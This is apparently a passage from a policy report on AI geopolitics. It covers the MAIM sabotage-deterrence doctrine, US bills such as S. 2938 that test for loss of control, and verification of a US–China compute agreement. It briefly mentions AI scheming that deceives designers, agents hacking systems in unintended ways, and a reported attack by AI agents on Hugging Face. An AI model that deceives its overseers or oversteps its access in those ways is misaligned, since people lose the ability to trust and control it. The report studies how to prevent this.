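Hendrycks and Khoja say that, as a last resort, a rival would learn from early attacks that it had crossed a line. But they also say that sabotage can deter even when nobody knows who was responsible. An attack can't easily communicate a red line while its source stays hidden. If engineers blame a spoiled training run on a software bug, their government learns nothing about anyone's red line. A state that wants to send a message has to let the rival see that it was responsible, and then it risks the retaliation that secrecy was supposed to prevent.

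### What if sabotage fails, or works too well?

Strategists distinguish between deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that an action will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which makes even a success too costly. Denial is usually less likely to cause escalation. MAIM starts as denial, but the MIRI essay argues that states probably couldn't sabotage enough of a rival's AI development for denial to work. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and AI hardware would be more varied and have more operators. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects. The essay reports that the sabotage observed slowed development but never stopped it, and acknowledges that the sample is limited. If denial fails, states would have to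 threaten targets outside AI, and MAIM would become deterrence by punishment, with its greater risk of escalation.

The RAND commentary argued that even if sabotage worked, a government might as well ignore the threat. Giving in means losing its AI program, while ignoring the threat means losing it only if the attack succeeds.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't have to prevent superintelligence to be useful. If rivals aim their sabotage at the riskiest methods, a determined builder has a reason to choose safer ones. Protecting a project takes resources away from research, and a state that ignores repeated warnings reveals its intentions. These arguments are plausible, but they support sabotage as a way to slow a rival down, which is a weaker claim than "assured malfunction."

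Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. These are one researcher's guesses, and as he says, the steps affect one another. For example, China is less likely to attack if it expects Washington to fight.

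The critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about who the aggressor would be. The RAND commentary called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja say those words describe the bid for total dominance, and that stopping it is self-defense. Delaney points out that cyberattacks on a rival are already normal, while missile strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside accepted practice. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the norms to change once officials understand the stakes, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

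### Is it like nuclear deterrence?

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side could strike first and survive the reply. *the jackpot jinx* argues that the resemblance is misleading because MAD is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own choice, and MAIM is not. The post gives four reasons: retaliation is uncertain, sabotage only delays a project, each state judges for itself what counts as dangerous, and states have unequal means of attack. Its payoff table gives superintelligence a potentially infinite value to the country that builds it, so racing always beats restraint.

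An infinite prize would outweigh any penalty, so assuming one implies that not even certain nuclear retaliation could deter anyone, which is implausible. If the prize is finite, whether deterrence works depends on the prize's size and on how reliable sabotage is. The post's four differences remain serious even if the prize is finite.

Hendrycks and Khoja call the comparison with MAD a teaching device. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM stops a project before it is finished, so it needs neither guaranteed retaliation nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. This answers much of the criticism, but they also compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program, which creates a new problem because Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A closer precedent may be the American nuclear monopoly of the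 1940s, which Moscow ended by building its own bomb rather than by attacking American bomb factories.

### Does anyone have to believe in loss of control?

Fear of domination alone would be enough to start a MAIM regime. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin would not stand by "if a U.S. monopoly on power was imminent." A leader could accept this argument while regarding runaway AI as science fiction.

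Whether the regime would hold is a different matter, and the simple game from the discussion of racing can illustrate this. In that game, winning is worth 10 and loss of control is worth −100. Suppose the rival holds back, a project costs 1, which the builder loses in any case, and sabotage either wrecks the project completely or does nothing. The table shows how reliable sabotage would have to be to make a lone bid not worth trying. (These numbers are invented too.)

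| Chance that the builder loses control | Value of a bid if nobody interferes, before the cost | Sabotage must succeed at least | What the rival expects if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 90% of the time | −10 |
| 2% | 7.8 | 87% | −11.8 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 78% | −14.5 |
| 8% | 1.2 | 17% | −17.2 |

The last column shows that a rival has reason to act even if the chance of losing control is zero, because doing nothing leaves it with −10. The third column shows how much the builder's fear matters. A government that sees no danger of losing control would be deterred only by sabotage that works nine times out of ten, far more often than is possible according to the MIRI essay. A government that sees an 8 percent danger gives up its bid if sabotage works about one time in six. If it saw a slightly greater danger, it would hold back without any threat of sabotage.

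The threat of punishment can deter a government that doesn't fear losing control. If a successful attack also did damage worth 10 to the builder, about a 45 percent chance of sabotage would be enough to deter such a government. The MIRI essay warns about this shift from denial to punishment. So MAIM can start without anyone believing in loss of control, but unless the builder believes in it, deterrence probably requires either very effective sabotage or threats that could lead to war.

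Fear of loss of control would also give more countries a reason to object. Hendrycks and Khoja note that a recursion would worry even the builder's allies, who don't expect to be conquered but would be harmed by any disaster. *agi governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, a later forum post, builds on a similar idea and proposes extending MAIM to many states. These states would declare in advance what would make them intervene and use those declarations to press others toward cooperation.

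Fear of domination could also disappear while the danger of losing control remained. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that one country would gain a decisive advantage, because rivals could steal its models and protect their nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could still open a huge gap. But if Wildeford is right and China stays a few months behind, Delaney says, China might see no need for sabotage because it could simply follow. Both countries might then start automated AI research at about the same time, with neither about to dominate the other. This might be the most dangerous race of all, but a version of MAIM that rested only on fear of domination would give neither country a reason to sabotage the other.

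### Does competitiveness undo deterrence?

Some of the competitiveness measures weaken the conditions that are supposed to make MAIM work. Hendrycks and Khoja list the fragile chip supply as a reason a rival could stop an American project. The same strategy recommends building more chip factories in the United States, which would make the supply less fragile. Building them may well be wise, since a war over Taiwan would be a disaster whatever happens with AI, but Beijing would lose one way of stopping an American project.

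Military AI makes it harder for a rival to tell what a data center is for. A center that plans drone operations and one that trains the next generation of models use similar chips, and the owner has good reasons to keep inspectors out of both. Security that keeps a criminal gang from stealing model weights also makes a foreign intelligence service's work harder. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should therefore leave laboratories somewhat short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is going on, while those who would rather see the United States race ahead should harden data centers in advance. A government that followed both the deterrence and the nonproliferation chapters of *Superintelligence Strategy* would have to stop terrorists while deliberately leaving room for Chinese spies, a policy that would be hard to justify to Congress.

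Hendrycks and colleagues want a state to be strong without making a sudden bid for dominance. A country can sell AI products and buy drones without automating AI research, and a healthier economy might make its leaders less desperate. But a rival can't see the intention behind that strength, so Beijing may see preparation to automate AI research in a chip advantage that Washington considers ordinary competition.

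The strategy's supporters have also emphasized its competitive side. When the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety presented it to policymakers, one endorser said they should put it into action "to ensure U.S. leadership." But MAIM would not allow any country a lead large enough to dominate, a limit that is hard to sell in Washington.

### Advice and policy in 2026

It would be difficult to tell whether a government had adopted MAIM, because it could practice the doctrine in secret, and covert sabotage of a training run is meant to look like an accident. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MAIM already described the situation between the AI superpowers. But a state that spies on foreign laboratories and prepares cyberattacks on them isn't necessarily following MAIM, since Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that intelligence agencies and cyber commands do this routinely.

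Trump's public position in 2026 doesn't fit the doctrine well. He wants to keep the American lead and treats it as a source of safety, whereas a president who accepted MAIM would also worry that too large a lead would invite an attack. The proposals by Fist and colleagues to extend the lead beyond two years have the same problem, since they would move the United States closer to the kind of advantage that China would be expected to sabotage under MAIM. These positions are evidence against the doctrine's influence, but none of them is a formal rejection of it.

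Some of the RAND critics have proposed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends that the two countries rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) advises the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They say their strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. If a country could survive a rival's breakthrough, it would have less reason to sabotage the rival's project. Neither proposal is government policy, and resilience offers little protection against a superintelligence that nobody controls.

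### Applying the three tests

MAIM partly passes the first test, whether both threats shape the measures. The ban on a recursion would be the same if Hendrycks and colleagues had never mentioned loss of control, because a recursion is also the quickest way to dominance. But they also ask the United States to leave its own data centers exposed. An American who feared only a Chinese victory would protect American projects and sabotage Chinese ones. Accepting vulnerability makes sense only if an American bid for dominance would be dangerous, either because people might lose control of the system or because the bid might start a war. Fear of war would be enough to justify this on its own, so the threat to humanity shapes the doctrine less than the paper's argument suggests.

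When the two threats call for different measures, MAIM generally responds to the threat of domination. If a careful country were far ahead of a careless one, the careless one would have a strong reason to sabotage the careful project, even though this could put the careless country in the lead. Two countries racing side by side might not provoke each other at all. Hendrycks and Khoja could avoid both outcomes by holding every country to the same ban on a recursion, even if it is level with its rivals. That version addresses loss of control, but it is closer to an arms control agreement backed by threats than to simple deterrence.

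A shock would put the doctrine under the most strain. A surprise like DeepSeek's would force officials to decide quickly, with poor information, whether to attack. A new president who believed the United States could win outright might drop the policy of staying vulnerable. A serious loss-of-control accident would presumably help, since a government afraid of its own project would be much easier to deter. Even if MAIM emerged, Delaney doubts it could last for years without verification, because each side would be tempted to break out first.

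## What do American bills that pair loss-of-control testing with China competition do?

A bill has to state publicly who must do what, while a government could practice deterrence by sabotage in secret, so legislation is better evidence of whether people who warn of both threats would act on both. Since late 2024, members of Congress have written several measures that touch on both foreign adversaries and AI that people can't control. The most detailed of the early ones is S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) introduced on 29 September 2025.

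### What S. 2938 would require

The bill covers AI systems that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, the same threshold as in California's SB 53. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a resolution approving it. If developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing, the department could not test them until Congress approved a new definition.

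Developers above the threshold would have to take part in a new testing program at the Department of Energy and give the department what it needed to run the program, which could include a model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a covered model, whether by selling access or by publishing the weights, without meeting both requirements. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

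The department would have 90 days to set up the program. It would offer classified tests, including some by "red teams", who try to break a model's safeguards as a skilled attacker would, and developers would get a report on the results. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licenses and the monitoring of AI hardware, and would update it every year. The department would have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence in case it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

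A company could release a model that did badly on every test, provided it had taken part and handed over what officials asked for, because the bill's ban on release does not depend on the results. The bill also doesn't define taking part, and the conflict between caution and pace depends on whether a developer must wait for its report or only submit the model. Submitting the model would cause a short delay, but the bill sets no deadline for the tests, so waiting for the report could hold up a release for months if the department were slow.

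### What counts as an "adverse AI incident"

The tests are supposed to measure how likely a system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident", which the bill defines with a list:

- a loss-of-control scenario
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist group or some other enemy of the US government will use the system as a weapon
- a threat to critical infrastructure
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets
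- scheming, meaning that a system deceives its designers or operators
- an attempt at any of these

The bill's list includes both framings, but it refers to China only indirectly, through the Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries, which also includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. Officials would collect data on every threat in the bill's list, and a developer's duties would be the same for each.

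Loss of control is more central to Hawley and Blumenthal's bill than the foreign adversary is. Without loss of control, the sections on scheming, superintelligence and "existential threats to humanity" would make little sense, whereas dropping the adversary would only give testers one less thing to look for. The Department of Energy suits either concern because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and employs people with clearance to handle secrets.

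The definition of loss of control is very broad, covering any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". A chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200 would qualify. The *Singapore Consensus* reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control. If testers applied the broader definition literally, they would report that almost every model is nearly certain to have an incident. This matters little while the government only gathers information, and officials would presumably ignore the trivial cases, but it would matter a lot if Congress later made licenses depend on the same definition.

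### MIRI's praise and the critics' objections

MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which gives only its author's views, welcomes the bill as a first step. The author likes that companies would have to disclose their most advanced systems before release, and that the sponsors took superintelligence seriously enough to mention nationalization. But the author sees gaps in the bill, which doesn't address superintelligence built abroad or require disclosure before a company trains a model or uses it internally.

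The second gap may be smaller than the post suggests. The bill counts anyone who takes steps to begin a large training run as a covered developer, and covered developers must supply information on request even if they have released nothing. The energy secretary could therefore probably ask for information about an unreleased model. But companies would not have to disclose such models unprompted, and the secretary would have to know what to ask for.

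The first gap involves competition with China. The ban on release applies to any "person" and to foreign commerce, which seems broad enough to cover a Chinese company that offers a model to Americans. In practice, a Chinese developer could publish its weights on a foreign website and ignore the fines, while American companies could not. MIRI's author wants the permanent plan to explain how the United States would be assured about foreign developers, most likely through international agreements and verification. Someone more worried about China would probably ask for a ban on Chinese models.

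A less-discussed problem is that the department could end up with the weights and training data of every leading American model, which would make it a major target for foreign spies. The bill makes the tests classified but has no other rules for protecting this material. A bill written mainly out of fear of Chinese espionage would have included such rules.

The most specific objection from the other side is in Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post by a commentator on security legislation. It acknowledges that the bill gives the department no power to regulate, but calls the duty to supply information, backed by a penalty, "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into an active one. The prediction is reasonable, since the bill orders the department to draft a plan for permanent oversight, but it is an objection only for those who don't want such oversight.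 The post also notes that the bill provides no new funding, a practical weakness for a program that would have to test the most advanced models.

By March 2026 the bill had another Republican supporter, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her position on the Commerce Committee might get the bill considered there, though opposition from the AI industry might still stop it. Six months later the bill had not had a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand one. In the passages Solender quotes, they cite "rogue AI agent swarms" and the weakness of tests run by industry, and they don't mention China.

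### Bills about China, and a law about AGI

Hawley had already introduced a bill about China, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act (S. 321), in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's model shook the stock market. It would ban trade in AI technology with China and stop Americans from doing AI research with Chinese institutions or investing in Chinese AI companies. It does not address loss of control. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill in January 2026.

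Hawley wrote one bill for each threat, eight months apart, and they barely overlap. He later moved further from both. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he said at a hearing on 30 September 2026 that he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and he complained about "all of this talk about the end of the world". He wanted companies to pay when their AI agents caused harm, for example by crashing a hospital's systems. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed a bill on this, the AI Agent Accountability Act.

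An older bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, referred to the rivalry in its title. Mitt Romney and four other senators from both parties introduced it in December 2024. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most advanced models before release, and it would have required cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. The sponsors were mainly worried that foreign adversaries or terrorists would use AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or to carry out cyberattacks. The bill would therefore have subjected American companies to safety testing because of a foreign threat. It lapsed when that Congress ended, about two weeks after it was introduced, which was too soon to show how much support it had.

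One measure did become law. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including AGI. The committee must study how such systems might develop, how far adversaries have progressed, and how the department should adopt and oversee them. Its instructions cover both threats, but it only has to study and report. The act went further on China by restricting American investment in Chinese technology, including AI.

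### The bills of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in September an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Both events revived proposals that start from the concern that humans could lose control of AI.

The FRONTIER Act has the widest reach among the bills with sponsors from both parties. Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts introduced it in the House that summer (in July according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and in June according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). Developers would have to report incidents and submit to independent audits. The commerce secretary could restrict or suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an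 "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike S. 2938, the bill would let the government stop a dangerous model, including one the company never released. Neither source mentions a duty that depends on China.

The AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. It would also let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

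Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz negotiated a bill on catastrophic AI risks with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they take reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. Thune said that Congress could do this "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race". By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

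Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in both chambers in late September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had staff and rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* puts the House bill's threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the one in S. 2938. Many existing models already exceed the House threshold, and developers couldn't even fine-tune them during the pause. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

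Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, ends by committing the United States to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, work with allies and "policies such as export controls". Chip controls, the main tool in the rivalry with China, would then be used to keep superintelligence from being built anywhere. But the pause at home would begin without waiting for China to agree to one. Readers who fear China most will find that reckless, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

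After Democrats won both chambers in November, Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original House backers, wrote on X that a pause, regulation of the industry and a superintelligence ban should be at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1". The bill she was calling for already existed, but her party's leaders had not adopted it.

### The White House Accord

Trump chose a voluntary route. On 29 September 2026 he and executives from Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of the board to oversee them all. (Reports differ on whether Sam Altman or Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI.)

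The Accord covers loss of control, though nobody used the term. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise to monitor the "alignment" of models and ensure they don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Because the controls apply during training, they cover more of a company's work than S. 2938's bar on release. But nobody can enforce them. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Companies pick their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common testing method. The signers acknowledged that, over time, it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law.

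Trump's actions around the Accord reflected the rivalry with China. Five days later, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to ensure that the United States "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The force is due to report on risks and opportunities by early February 2027. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) covers both the Accord and his refusal to cooperate with Beijing.

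### Which threat triggers which duty

| Measure | What the foreign threat triggers | What loss of control triggers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | Review of models before release, checks on cloud customers | Little of its own | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| S. 321, 2025 | Bans on AI trade, research and investment with China | Nothing | Not passed |
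| S. 2938, 2025 | One category of tests | Tests, and options for handling superintelligence | Not passed |
| AGI steering committee, 2025 | A study of adversaries' progress | A study of how to oversee such systems | Law |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | No separate duty in the summaries | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Trahan rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Export controls in support of a worldwide ban | A pause, a ban and a new department | In committee |
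| White House Accord, 2026 | Nothing | Voluntary controls and audits | Signed, not enforceable |

### Did the China clauses change anything?

Sponsors might add China to a safety bill to win over senators who care more about the rivalry, but there is little evidence that this worked. None of the bills that pair the two threats reached a floor vote, so there are no votes to compare. Blackburn joined S. 2938, but nothing shows that the adversary clause was the reason. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act found Republican sponsors without any apparent China duty, so such a clause isn't necessary for support from both parties. The steering committee passed inside a huge annual defense act that Congress treats as essential, and few members can have voted for it because of a committee on AGI.

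Measures aimed only at China did better with congressional leaders. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add chip restrictions to the defense act for fiscal year 2027, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or renting them to Chinese users remotely. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding such restrictions, although Johnson had said in September that AI legislation couldn't be rushed. The timing complicates the comparison, because a scandal about suspected Chinese espionage and Nvidia had just dominated the news. A loss-of-control incident with the same publicity might have swayed Johnson too, but the Hugging Face attack apparently didn't.

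The China clauses changed little of the bills' substance, except in the Romney bill, where foreign misuse was the reason for the tests. In the newer safety bills and the statements around them, the rivalry mostly appears as a promise that regulation will not make the United States fall behind, as in Thune's remark about staying ahead in the race. A spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, promised laws against serious risks "while keeping America at the forefront of innovation", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. These promises could still affect a final bill, since negotiators who have made them will find it hard to accept a long delay before a model's release.

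Opponents of regulation did use the race with China. In a 14 September post, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and claimed that Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports an earlier, milder version in which he favored kill switches but warned that heavy regulation could make the United States lose the technology race. He was arguing against regulation in general, so his argument didn't depend on the China clause in S. 2938, and the clause didn't protect the bill's sponsors from it.

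His administration has also been less strict about the race when the issue was chip sales. Lau and colleagues cite records showing that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Supporters of such sales say they keep China dependent on American technology. Even so, an administration that approves that many chips for China can't easily argue that a few months of safety testing would endanger the American lead.

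None of this shows that rivalry with China stopped the safety bills. Cruz blamed disagreement between the parties, and the negotiators were still arguing over whether courts should decide when to block a model and whether to override state laws. The House went home for six weeks before the election. Trump had suggested he wouldn't sign new rules, citing the stock market and data centers as well as China.

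### How the measures fare on the three tests

S. 2938 addresses the shared threat to humanity, apart from one clause about adversaries, while S. 321 is only about China. The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to combining the two threats, because it would use export controls, a tool of the rivalry with China, for a purpose that Americans would first have to accept for themselves. The steering committee's instructions also cover both threats, but they don't require anyone outside the Pentagon to act.

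When safety conflicts with keeping the lead over China, Sanders and Casar would give up the lead. Trump puts the lead first, since the Accord lets a company do less safety work if it finds that work too slow. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would postpone the choice. It would collect the evidence and leave a later Congress to decide whether to hold back a model that had failed its tests while a Chinese competitor went ahead.

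The shocks of 2026 mostly helped the safety side of the bills. The Hugging Face attack gave Hawley and Blumenthal a concrete event to cite, although Hawley then focused on liability. The next shock is the election, which will leave Democrats with 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 that most bills need and 11 short of the number needed to override a veto. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may advance her FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes, including new audits of AI systems that help build their successors. In early December, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, found no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain.

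## Can verification win over people who distrust Beijing?

Opponents of American limits on AI often say that China would not accept any limits. Advocates of an international agreement answer that verification could show whether Beijing kept its word. The hardest people for them to persuade are China hawks, who distrust Beijing and want a firm policy toward it. A treaty needs two-thirds of the votes in the Senate, or 67 if every senator votes. Even after their gains in November, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican votes. A president could make a lesser agreement without the Senate, but the next president could drop it.

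### The argument in steps

Shlomit Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a safety pact should assume no trust at all. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Hawks oppose limits on AI because China would cheat and the United States would fall behind.
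2. Monitoring could catch cheating early enough for the United States to respond.
3. The monitoring would not give away secrets worth more than the limits.
4. China would want the limits enough to accept the same monitoring.
5. A hawk can therefore accept limits without trusting Beijing.

Wagman admits that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that following the rules is the better choice. Governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a jump in how much AI research AI systems do on their own, and would slow or stop specified kinds of development when those signs appeared.

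Critics reject different steps of the argument. *AI Dialogue with China*, published in May 2026 by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, denies that monitoring could catch cheating. Senator Richard Blumenthal doubts that the United States could deal with China without losing secrets. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) questions China's willingness, arguing that Beijing won't agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Trump's stated position conflicts with the first step, because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China, and China's honesty would not ensure that.

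### How much detection is enough?

The simple game from the discussion of racing gives a rough estimate of how reliable inspections must be. In the version with the smallest risks, people lose control of AI 5 percent of the time if both states race and 2 percent if only one does. Each state gets a payoff of 0 if both hold back. A state that cheats without being caught expects 7.8, but if its rival catches it in time, both race and each expects −5. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time passes about 61 percent, so inspectors could miss one cheat in three and still deter cheating.

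A hawk who sees no danger of losing control of AI values a race between equals at 0, the same as mutual restraint. An agreement gains him nothing, and any chance that China cheats undetected makes it a loss. If he expects the United States to win more often than not, he prefers the race even to a treaty that China is certain to keep. Better inspections can't persuade him, because cheating isn't his main objection. Daley (2026) makes the general point in *Proving the Negative*: "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists."

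The same goes for Beijing. If getting caught only restarted the race, Chinese leaders who saw no danger would cheat unless they were certain to be caught. But if sanctions hurt them as much as winning would help them, a 50 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter them. So Wagman is right to ask for penalties as well as detection, but somebody has to be willing to impose them.

### What MIRI's draft agreement would ban

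In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published one of the most detailed drafts of a US–China agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban any new training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in S. 2938. This limit is strict, since by the paper's figures DeepSeek-R1, one of the models behind the shock of January 2025, took about four times as much. An international body would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, but the draft would also limit further training of them.

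The draft measures chips in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. Anyone who connected more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that ran the monitoring.

The council would also approve challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that another country suspects. The council's own initiatives need consensus, and if that rule also covered inspections, a suspected country could block a visit to its own site, much as the Soviet Union could veto complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a partial remedy from nuclear nonproliferation, which is to presume that a country is breaking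 the rules if it refuses to cooperate.

Limits on computing wouldn't be enough by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After five years, a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take about 4 × 10^21, below even the monitored range. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods. Its enforcers would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A suspicious government would find this restriction the hardest to check, since a new algorithm needn't leave any physical trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that work on verification could also help people evade the rules.

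### Counting and locating chips

New chips are fairly easy to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could start at those factories.

Existing chips are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten think owners could be found for much of the other 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

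How much this matters depends on how small a hidden cluster can be and still do harm. The table combines their findings on detection with the limit in MIRI's draft. The last column is calculated by division, assuming the chips work together at half their top speed.

| Size of hidden cluster, in H100-equivalents | Power | What might give it away | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
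| 16 | 0.016 MW | Nothing, and the draft permits it | 4 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very little, since it fits in a shipping container | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or a supermarket's | 3 weeks |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on an oddly small building | 2 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Power use and cooling that are difficult to conceal | 6 hours |

Satellites can mostly find data centers of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody hides them. A program that searched satellite images for data centers found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. If a state hides a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents going undetected. They note that their estimate rests on one analysis of public information and that intelligence agencies may do better.

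By this arithmetic, a hidden cluster that satellites would probably miss could break MIRI's limit within a month. The looser limit of 10^26 would be much easier to enforce, because 1,000 chips would need more than six years to reach it and 10,000 would need about eight months. But it would also allow more capable models, so a hawk has most reason to distrust the limit that best protects against loss of control.

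### Confirming what chips are used for

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to learn what the chips are doing, mainly whether they are training new models or running existing ones. A data center could declare its work, and inspectors could rerun a random sample to see whether they get the same results. They could also record the traffic between chips, and use power meters to estimate how much computing took place and whether the declared work accounts for all of it. The check has to be precise, because hiding 1 percent of the work at a center with 100,000 chips would be equivalent to running a secret cluster of 1,000.

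In a working paper, Baker and colleagues, most of them RAND researchers, describe six largely independent ways to check an agreement: security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but the technical ones were probably too easy to get around in July 2025 for governments to depend on.

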